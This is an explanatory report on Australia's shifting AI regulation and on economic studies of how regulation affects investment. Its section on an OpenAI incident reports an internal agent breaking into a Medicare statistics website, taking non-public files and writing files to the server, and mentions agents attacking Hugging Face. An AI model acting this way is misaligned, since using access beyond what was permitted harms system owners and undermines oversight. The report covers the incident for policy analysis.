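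The department proposed two ways for AI to count as high-risk. The first was based on how the AI is used. Organisations would assess how severe and widespread the harm from a particular use could be, or consult a list of uses like the EU's. The second was for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully predict. Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* reports that the government proposed to cover all such models, but MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* notes that the government also asked whether to cover only a riskier subset. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* asked for a clearer definition of high-risk AI.

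The government had not decided how to turn the guardrails into law. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) describes three options: amending existing laws one sector at a time, passing a framework law that those sector laws would follow, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy. The public had a month to comment, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

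The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defended the proposal partly on economic grounds. It hoped the guardrails would build public trust and give businesses more certainty, and so "drive AI adoption across the economy". This is the complement hypothesis, which the government's economic advisers soon argued against.

### The Productivity Commission's advice

The Productivity Commission advises the Australian government on economic policy. In August 2025, the interim version of its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) recommended pausing work on the guardrails until officials had finished checking existing laws for gaps. The Commission thought the government should write AI-specific rules only as "a last resort", as Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reports.

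Its main argument was that most harms from AI are already illegal. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the law whether it uses AI or a spreadsheet, so a second set of rules might add paperwork but little protection. Regulators could adapt existing laws where AI exposed a weakness. In its final report that December, the Productivity Commission warned that badly designed regulation could "stifle the adoption and development of AI".

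This argument had some merit because of the guardrails' scope. A small language model that a university releases for free is general-purpose, as OpenAI's models are, so a rule for all general-purpose models could have required the university to carry out conformity assessments too.

The Productivity Commission estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to the Australian economy over a decade, though it called the full effects uncertain. It also estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by 4.3% over the same period. These seem to be the same estimate in two forms, because Australia produces about A$2.7 trillion a year and 4.3% of that is A$116 billion. If so, the A$116 billion is the extra output in a single year at the end of the decade, assuming people work as many hours as before.

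An increase of 4.3% over ten years is about 0.42% a year, close to the bottom of the OECD's range for Britain, so the Commission was fairly cautious about AI's benefits. Even if the guardrails had delayed every benefit of AI by a full year, output in the tenth year would have been only about A$12 billion lower. The guardrails also covered only high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

Supporters of the guardrails thought waiting was also risky. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) argued that AI was spreading into critical areas so quickly that delaying safeguards could cause significant harm to people and institutions.

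### The National AI Plan and the safety institute

The government largely took the Commission's advice. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails. According to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025), the plan's main aims were to attract investment in data centres, retrain workers and spread the gains from higher productivity. It also promised to criminalise abuse such as deepfakes, so Australia, like Britain, was more willing to punish people who misuse AI than to regulate the companies that develop it.

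The plan's main new safety measure was an AI Safety Institute, budgeted at A$29.9 million and due to open in early 2026. The institute was to test advanced models, monitor new risks and advise regulators. It had no power to require developers to provide their models or to block a release.

In April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) replied to a Senate committee that had recommended a dedicated AI law. The government listed the institute among its safety measures and said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks.

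That policy lasted another three months. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his own department. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) calls this a reversal. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the government published its priorities for consumer safety five days later, and that parliament appointed a joint committee on AI in August.

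The July standards differed from the old guardrails. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, is mostly about data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The ministers also wanted artists to control whether companies train AI on their work. In the announcement, safety is mainly one of several requirements for companies. The ministers promised faster approvals for data centres in return, so they evidently still wanted the investment.

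### The OpenAI incident

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. When the agent could not get the data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The website belongs to Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

The agent retrieved public and non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

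The slow response did more political damage. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
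| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It told Australia four weeks later, by writing to an address for public reports of security flaws. The company said it used the time to check the facts. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

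The government was slow too. Australia's AI Safety Institute, created to deal with risks like this one, did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, explains that officials had designed their procedures for malicious attacks. They were unsure how unusual this incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

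### What existing law could do

The incident was a hard test of the policy of relying on existing law. In *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the law firm Sparke Helmore looks to criminal and privacy law for rules that might apply when AI gets into a system without permission.

Australia's Criminal Code bans unauthorised access to restricted data, but prosecutors generally have to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is true, prosecutors would struggle to convict the company or its staff, and they cannot prosecute an AI agent. Several Australian experts still wanted a prosecution. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

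Privacy law was even less useful, because it protects personal information and investigators had not found that the agent accessed any. It also places the duty to report a data breach on the organisation that holds the data, in this case Services Australia.

Officials could therefore ask OpenAI for information, and police could use their ordinary powers to investigate a suspected crime. But no AI law required the company to report what its agent had done, hand over its records or let the government test the model. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It describes OpenAI as constructive once the company had made contact, but Australia got this cooperation only after OpenAI decided to offer it.

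### Would the guardrails have covered it?

The agent was collecting statistics, which, unlike hiring or medical diagnosis, is not a high-risk use, so the guardrails could have applied only through the rule for general-purpose models. The model behind the agent would almost certainly have met the definition of a general-purpose model, and it would probably have been covered even if the government had limited the rule to the riskier models.

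It is less clear that the guardrails would have applied to what OpenAI was doing at the time. The company was evaluating an internal model that it had not put on the Australian market. A required conformity assessment before sale would not have helped, and required testing before deployment might not have either, since the accident happened during an evaluation. But the department wanted developers to take precautions "across the AI lifecycle", so a regulator could have argued that the risk management and human oversight duties began earlier. Parliament would also have had to apply those duties to an American company's work outside Australia.

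If the guardrails had applied, better monitoring might have stopped the agent or at least revealed the break-in sooner. But none of the ten guardrails required incidents to be reported to the government, so they might not have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

An AI act could have created a regulator responsible for OpenAI, whereas amendments to banking, medical and employment laws might have left no regulator responsible for this incident. Any law passed in 2025 might also not have been in force by June 2026, given how long the EU has taken to prepare its own rules.

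The guardrails as proposed would probably not have prevented the incident or made OpenAI report it sooner. That does not mean dropping them was right, because parliament could have added a reporting duty while debating a bill. The Productivity Commission's advice also allowed for AI-specific rules where existing law fails, and it may well fail for a break-in that no human intended.

### A regulator after all

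In September, ministers began to consider making AI companies report security breaches that their products cause, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November, the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks, so Australia would separate testing from punishment, as the Tony Blair Institute has suggested for Britain.

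Albanese had announced the mandatory standards eight weeks before OpenAI's email, so the incident did not cause Australia's return to regulation. But it probably changed what the standards will contain. In July the ministers gave the most detail on electricity, water and copyright, and by November they were promising safety tests and penalties.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees bribe foreign officials. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Much would depend on which steps courts regard as reasonable, which is hard to say because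 developers are often surprised by what their models do.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. The review partly answers this by proposing staff exchanges with AI companies. It also says Australia should keep encouraging those companies to do research and training there, because their presence would give the government more leverage to enforce rules. Britain's business secretary, by contrast, worries that rules will drive AI companies away. The Australian approach could work, but a government that has spent years trying to attract a company may also be reluctant to fine it.

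The government plans to introduce the legislation in early 2027. Until parliament passes it, a company whose agent breaks into an Australian website will have much the same duties as OpenAI had in June.

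## How earlier regulation changed investment

Most laws written for AI are less than two years old or have yet to take effect, so economists have had little time to measure their effect on investment. They have better evidence on older rules covering privacy, employment, finance and pollution. Some of those rules probably drove investors away from young companies, but studies that make poor comparisons can easily overstate the effect.

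### Comparing two changes

Suppose a region passes a technology law and investors make fewer deals there the next year. The law may be the reason, but so may higher interest rates or a fall in share prices. Difference-in-differences is a method that compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period. Here is an invented example:

| | Deals before the law | Deals after the law | Change |
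|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated region | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The estimated effect is −20 − 10 = −30 deals. This assumes that without the law, the region would also have gained ten deals and reached 110 instead of 80.

This comparison is valid only if investment in the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but researchers can check whether the trends matched in earlier years. Even if they did, a recession that hits only the regulated region just after the law starts would still look like an effect of the law.

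The estimate is also accurate only if the law doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose both places would have stayed at 100 deals without the law, and the ten extra deals elsewhere came from investors who had left the regulated region. The region then lost 20 deals and the world lost ten, but the method still estimates a loss of 30.

*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains that studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have a serious problem because there are few unaffected companies to use for comparison. The law covers nearly all of Europe as well as foreign companies that sell to Europeans, and some of those foreign companies changed how they handle data worldwide.

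### Venture capital after the GDPR

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and they must let people see and delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's global annual revenue, whichever is higher. The GDPR is a useful precedent for broad AI laws because it applies across the economy and companies were unsure at first what counted as compliance.

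The best-known estimate of the GDPR's effect on investment comes from *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. The study compared European ventures with American ones, using two commercial databases of deals made between January 2014 and April 2019. According to INFORMS (2021), the study's publisher, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result.

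The drop was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by the same economists, reports that first funding rounds fell by 17.8%. The fall was 22.7% for consumer-facing ventures and 12.4% for business-facing ones.

One would expect this pattern if the GDPR caused the fall, because a privacy law should most harm companies that depend on consumers' data. But young companies are also the riskiest investments, and investors who were nervous about Europe for another reason might have dropped them first. They had at least one such reason, since Britain, a large venture capital market, was negotiating its exit from the EU.

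Some European companies that sell what others need to comply with the GDPR also gained. *Academic report*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, says that investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50% after the GDPR.

### Whether the effect lasted

A follow-up study by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, extended the data to the end of 2019, covering nearly 98,000 deals across 24 European countries, including Britain, and the American states. Deals in Europe involving American investors fell by up to 26% in the first ten months of enforcement. By the end of 2019, the decline had narrowed to about 15%.

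After a year and a half, the effect had shrunk but not disappeared. The pandemic began soon afterwards and disrupted investment everywhere, which makes it hard to tell how the effect changed after that.

American investors pulled back more than Europeans did. The number of European deals led by Americans fell by about 21%, and the money in those deals fell by about 13%. For deals led by Europeans, the declines were 13% and 4.5%, and the evidence for them was weaker. Jia and colleagues estimate that the lost investment from deals with American participation was more than $1.58 billion a year.

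Distance probably explains the difference. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and an investor in California knows less than one in Berlin about how strict the German authorities will be. American investors partly solved this problem by joining deals led by a European investor, which may be one reason the effect shrank.

In a revised version of the follow-up, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) better addressed the objection about Brexit by using a triple difference, which also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not. If Brexit deterred investors from all European companies equally, that effect cancels out. They still found that deals with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%, in relative terms, in the European industries most exposed to the GDPR.

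This is better evidence that the GDPR affected investment, although it covers only one kind of deal. The estimate could still be wrong if something else hurt data-heavy European industries in the same period. It also leaves out any harm the law did to all industries alike.

Other effects of the GDPR varied widely in how long they lasted. Johnson reports that websites began sharing data with fewer outside technology companies, then returned to the old level within months. Regulators did not fine that industry until the end of 2020. By contrast, European firms' data storage on Microsoft's cloud service fell further over time, and in the second year was down 26% relative to American firms'. One of the law's aims was to reduce the amount of data companies hold, so this decline may be a success as well as a drawback.

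None of the venture studies puts a value on privacy, so they can't show on their own whether the GDPR was worth having. Johnson cites a survey of Polish students whose answers implied that four of the GDPR's rights were worth €6.50 per person per month. For about 450 million people, that is roughly €35 billion a year. The figure is very rough, because students may not resemble other Europeans and people often say they would pay more than they really would. But even a tenth of it would exceed the lost American investment.

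### A third of all apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that more than a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

Most of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of new apps mattered more. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will become popular, so a rule that stops half of all launches also stops many future successes. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the app market and estimated that the fall in launches would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

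The study could not use difference-in-differences, because the GDPR applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is. It instead compared the same market before and after the law, so anything else that changed in 2018 could distort the result.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), two Oxford computer scientists, replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store on a large scale for the first time that year. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before enforcement of the GDPR began. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store shrank by about a tenth both before and after the GDPR, without a sudden drop. If the law had made a third of apps unprofitable, many should have disappeared from Apple's store as well.

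This criticism applies less to the estimate for new apps. According to Janßen and colleagues, launches fell from roughly 200,000 a quarter to about half that on both Google's and Apple's stores, and Google's clear-out cannot explain the fall at Apple. But launches had started to fall before May 2018, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app market was filling up anyway.

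Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already developed. These answers confirm that the law kept some apps off the market but suggest a smaller effect than the headline numbers, although the survey could not reach developers who had already gone out of business.

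### The fiftieth employee

Economists can also compare companies on either side of a legal threshold. In France, a company with 50 employees has many more duties than one with 49, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and sharing profits with its staff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) used this threshold to study how labour rules affect invention.

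If a company with 49 employees invents a better pump, it will have to hire people to make and sell the pump, and its fiftieth employee will bring all the new regulatory duties at once. The invention is therefore worth less to this company than to one with 20 employees or 200, so the company has less reason to spend money on research.

The French data fit this explanation. Larger companies are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of companies with patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size also responded less when demand for their products grew abroad. Using a model fitted to these data, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. The loss was mostly in small improvements rather than radical inventions.

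The drop below the threshold appears directly in the data, but the 5% depends on a model's estimate of how much companies of every size would invent without the rules. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since many companies never patent their best ideas.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found that some French companies under-report their workforce to stay at 49 employees on paper. These companies avoid the duties that begin at 50 without giving up any growth, so the threshold may affect companies' reported size more than their actual size.

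### Testing under supervision

Britain's financial regulator opened the world's first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016 and admitted companies in groups. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared companies that entered with similar ones that had not. Those that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years and were about 50% more likely to raise any capital.

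The regulator chose which companies to admit, so the sandbox may have contained good companies that investors would have backed anyway. Because the groups entered at different times, Cornelli and colleagues could compare companies already admitted with those admitted later. This comparison removes much of the problem, but not all of it, because a company may apply just when its product is ready and it is about to raise money. The version they published in 2024 kept the main result and found that sandbox companies were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

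Even if the sandbox caused the whole increase, investment across the country may have risen by less than 15%, because investors may have moved money to companies in the sandbox from rivals outside it.

Both sides of the argument about growth and safety can cite this study. Companies in a sandbox may find it cheaper to deal with the rules, which supports the view that regulation is a burden. But a regulator also watches them closely, which seems to have reassured investors. Matt Clifford took the view that oversight reassures investors in his plan for the British government.

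### Rules that make companies invent

In 1991, the economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to innovate, and that the resulting savings sometimes exceed the cost of complying. For example, a company that has to stop dumping a chemical may find a process that uses less of it. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is only that the rules cause innovation, while the strong version is that they also make companies more competitive.

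*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole countries or regions than of single companies or industries.

These findings don't justify certainty that environmental rules ruin businesses or that they pay for themselves. The positive results for countries are also hard to interpret, because rich and inventive countries may choose stricter rules. An average over many kinds of rule can also hide the differences between good and bad ones, and Porter's claim was only about well-designed rules.

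The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental regulation spurs some innovation, has more support. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries spent more on research after their costs of complying with environmental rules rose, but did not obtain more patents. Some of the extra research may have gone into meeting the rules and produced little else.

Similarly, the number of companies selling privacy technology grew almost eightfold between 2017 and 2023, according to a survey that Johnson cites. This new industry's revenue is also a compliance cost for other companies, so counting it only as growth would be a mistake.

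### What formal models predict

Without good data on AI laws, some researchers build mathematical models of how companies would respond to them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. "Investment" here means spending on safety, such as extra training to prevent bad advice, rather than spending on data centres.

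The companies make their decisions in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. It negotiates a fee with each travel agency.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Accidents cost an agency money, such as when the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to spend on safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. But each extra dollar of training prevents fewer accidents than the last, so at some point more training is no longer worth the money.

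The effect of a legal minimum for safety depends on how strict it is. Suppose that without one, a developer would spend $10 million a year on safety and make a profit of $40 million. The table shows how three different minimums would affect the developer, ignoring any higher fees that a safer model might earn.

| Legal minimum | Safety spending | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $10 million, as before | $40 million, as before |
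| $20 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| $60 million | None, because the developer leaves the market | None, instead of a loss of $10 million |

A duty can therefore leave safety spending unchanged, raise it, or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy finds much the same pattern when the law regulates the travel agencies instead, except that agencies may stop using AI if the rule is too strict.

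In the model, a moderate minimum safety standard for the developer can raise the industry's total profit. A safer AI model helps every agency, but the developer receives only part of that benefit in fees, so it may spend too little on safety. The agencies would gain if they all paid it to do more, but each negotiates alone. A legal minimum can solve this problem. This gives the complement hypothesis some support that does not depend on public trust.

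These results depend on the model's assumptions. Tsoy notes that an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with a single buyer and a simpler cost formula, predicts that weak safety rules can reduce safety spending. Tsoy's model assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and it leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for laws on frontier models.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model policies other than a safety duty. In their economic model, subsidies for computing benefit consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Policies that make companies compete on quality, such as stopping them from exaggerating what their AI can do, always benefit consumers. But these policies reduce the profits of companies that build products on the developer's AI model, which could discourage some start-ups.

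### Which findings carry over to AI

A few very large companies make most of the investment in AI, whereas the GDPR studies count deals by thousands of small ones. In a hypothetical country with 100 start-up deals worth $10 million each and one data-centre project worth $10 billion, a law that stopped 20 of the start-up deals would reduce the number of deals by about 20% but total investment by less than 2%. A law that stopped only the data-centre project would reduce the number of deals by 1% and total investment by 91%.

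The venture studies are good at detecting the first kind of loss but provide almost no evidence about the second. Economists can't easily use the same methods to study the second kind, because a company's decision about a single site may depend on electricity, tax or a personal promise to a president, and there are too few such decisions to average out these other causes.

The GDPR results are most relevant to AI laws that cover small companies, such as the EU's rules for high-risk systems and South Korea's for high-impact AI. A start-up that sells hiring software is the same kind of company that lost investors in 2018. The results are less relevant to California's law on frontier models, because its heaviest duties fall on large developers, which can afford lawyers and do not need to reassure venture capitalists unfamiliar with regulation.

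The GDPR also supports the worry that broad rules protect large companies from smaller rivals. Johnson reports that it harmed smaller firms more than larger ones and increased concentration in the market for data services. A broad AI law could do the same even if total investment hardly changed.

Uncertainty about the rules probably matters for AI start-ups too. The GDPR's effect on deals was greatest in the first months, when companies and investors knew least about what regulators would accept. This is another reason for the EU to finish its technical standards before the duties begin.

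The French findings are a warning about thresholds, mainly for rules that apply to small companies. A firm with 49 employees may well stop hiring to avoid having to set up a works council, but a developer just below California's revenue threshold of $500 million is unlikely to stop growing to avoid writing a safety plan. It might more easily keep a training run just below a computing threshold if the resulting model were nearly as good.

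The sandbox study also concerns young companies that need outside money. Its results suggest that AI sandboxes will help start-ups, but not that they will attract frontier laboratories, which already have investors and can talk to ministers directly.

The fear of losing investment to a more lenient neighbour may also be stronger in AI. Jia and colleagues compared privacy law to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may do better by keeping its rules lax even if all would be better off if they all had strict rules. With venture capital, each country risks losing many small deals, while in AI a government may be bargaining with one company over one project worth billions.

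## Whether AI rules explain where AI money goes

American companies received 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, and the United States has no general federal law on AI. Light rules may have attracted the money. The table checks this explanation against other countries, using approximate populations and investment figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute.

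| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Per person, roughly | AI rules that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $840 | No general federal law; several state laws |
| China | $12.4 billion | $9 | Binding rules for public chatbots and similar services |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | $85 | No AI act |
| France | $4.4 billion | $65 | EU AI Act, partly in force |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | $45 | EU AI Act, partly in force |
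| Australia | $2.5 billion | $90 | No AI act |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | $35 | AI Basic Act passed, not yet in force |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | $9 | AI Promotion Act, without penalties |

Britain and Australia received slightly more AI money per person than France, as the conflict hypothesis predicts. But Japan, whose AI law has no penalties, received about a seventh as much per person as France did under the AI Act. Britain had no AI act and received only a tenth as much per person as the United States, so something other than AI rules must explain most of the American lead.

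Between 2024 and 2025, private AI investment rose by 160% in the United States, 32% in China and 7% in Europe. The AI Act's first duties began in 2025, but the gap of 153 percentage points between American and European growth is a poor estimate of the act's effect. A careless difference-in-differences calculation would attribute the whole gap to the act by assuming that European investment would otherwise have grown as fast as American investment. That is implausible because a few American companies were raising sums that no European company could.

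A country's rank in AI investment can depend on whether it happens to have one or two famous companies. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts very large deals at about 73% of the value of global AI investment. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year. If OpenAI had been French, France's total would have been ten times as large under the same law.

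Stanford HAI's ranking counts venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It leaves out what established companies spend on their own data centres. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025.

Newer figures show even more concentration. HumanXAI (2026), a newsletter citing the Crunchbase database, reports that start-ups worldwide raised a record $189 billion in February 2026, and that 83% of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless taxi company Waymo. HumanXAI's *Europe's $17.6B quarter reveals a continent betting on physical AI* (2026) reports that European start-ups raised $17.6 billion in the first quarter, 30% more than a year earlier, and that 52% of it went to AI companies. The AI Act's high-risk duties were still due to begin in August 2026, but investors may have expected a delay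 because the Commission had already proposed one.

### California and China

Companies in California received $218 billion in private AI investment in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). That was about three quarters of the US total and 63% of the world total. California also has some of the country's best-known AI laws.

California is a less extreme case than its reputation suggests. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from UC Davis, reports that California has introduced more AI bills than almost any other state but is not among the ten that have passed the most. All of the 2025 money also arrived before the state's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

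The record February is therefore a better test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo all have their headquarters in California, and together they raised $156 billion in the second month of the state's new law, SB 53. Investors had little to fear from the law, because its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a thousandth of one percent of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised. Moving to Texas would not have helped the companies much, because SB 53 applies regardless of where a developer has its headquarters.

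The EU's AI Act covers American companies that sell in Europe, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving to the United States unless it also gives up its European customers. European start-ups are still more exposed to the Act than American ones because they usually sell at home first.

California's experience suggests that a narrow safety law does not deter investors in very large companies, though the state might have attracted even more investment without its laws. The investment may also have contributed to the rules, because legislators have more reason to regulate AI when the biggest developers are in their state.

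China has extensive rules too. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must register them with the authorities and pass a security assessment. But China's developers also lack chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading American designer, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Repealing China's chatbot rules would not increase the supply of chips.

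China's $12.4 billion is also misleading because it leaves out state funding. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and in March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

Skilled workers may also explain the American lead. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Investment still kept rising, which suggests that investors care more about the people and companies already in the country than about new arrivals.

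### Studies of the AI Act and state laws

A few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the AI Act. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare patenting in the EU and the United States before and after three EU policies: the GDPR, the European Green Deal on climate and the AI Act. It also compares the EU with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the EU's earlier patenting trend.

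European patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three policies, and in AI the EU did better than the United States. Tomić and Dragičević then examined why the EU spends less of its income on research and development than the United States does. Differences in regulatory strictness explained about 2% of the gap. They attributed the rest to structural differences, such as shallower capital markets, a different mix of industries and less public research funding.

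These results seriously weaken the case that regulation is Europe's main problem, but they provide little evidence about the effects of the AI Act's own requirements. The European Patent Office publishes applications 18 months after filing, so data released in February 2026 barely cover the period after the act became law in mid-2024. Patent data also measure inventions rather than investment, so they would miss an investor's decision to abandon a start-up that had never filed a patent. The EU also supported AI with research money and a €43 billion programme for the chip industry, which could have hidden some harm caused by the act.

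*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) covers one industry, medical devices that use AI. It compares approvals, patents and venture funding before and after the act's announcement, using six years of data. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that OECD figures showed a difference between EU and non-EU countries. The paper's other sources cover devices and patents, so the OECD figures are probably the ones on venture funding, which would make this exception the most important result for investment.

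Investors may also have expected the act to help some companies. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a 2026 IMF working paper, studied share prices around the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Companies that combined a large EU presence with fast hiring in AI earned higher returns when the proposal was announced, and the effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The paper attributes this to their experience with European regulators, which gave them an advantage over less experienced competitors. The finding fits the worry that broad rules protect established firms, but it does not show whether total investment rose or fell.

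None of these studies counts new AI companies, which the GDPR research suggests would suffer most. There do not yet seem to be any studies of how the AI Act's delay affected investment, or of how American state AI laws affected funding, hiring or where companies locate.

The best-known estimate of a state AI law's economic effect is a forecast. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's original AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so the projection can't be checked against actual results.

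### What founders and investors report

Survey evidence gives a gloomier picture of Europe. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, an opinion piece, seems to describe the same survey and adds that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain reported launch delays.

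The AI Act cannot explain the British delays. The developers who changed their features mostly blamed data handling and safety checks, which again points at least partly to privacy law.

Survey respondents who want lighter rules also have good reason to say that the present ones hurt. ActuIA reports on an earlier survey of 113 European start-ups and seven venture funds about a draft of the AI Act. The organisers shared the results with members of the European Parliament in the hope of influencing the law. Only 65% of the start-ups had known about the act beforehand, so the rest were predicting the effects of a law they had just heard of.

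Founders' fears about the EU's AI Act can reduce investment in Europe if investors share them, even when the fears are wrong. In mid-2025, more than thirty founders and venture investors signed an open letter against the act, according to Vestbee. A survey could measure this effect better by asking investors which deals they turned down, and why, than by asking whether they worry about regulation.

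### Britain's pledges and its power supply

Britain had light rules and an eager government, so it is a useful case for studying what else AI investment needs. By January 2026, the UK government had counted £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025. It also reported that British AI firms raised £6.0 billion in 2025, up from £3.3 billion in 2024. The 2025 total was about $8 billion at the exchange rates of the time, a third more than Stanford's figure for Britain, so estimates of that year's investment depend on the database used.

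Britain's 82% rise in a year, compared with Europe's 7%, is probably the best evidence that its approach attracts investors. But the two figures come from different sources, and one or two large deals could account for much of Britain's rise.

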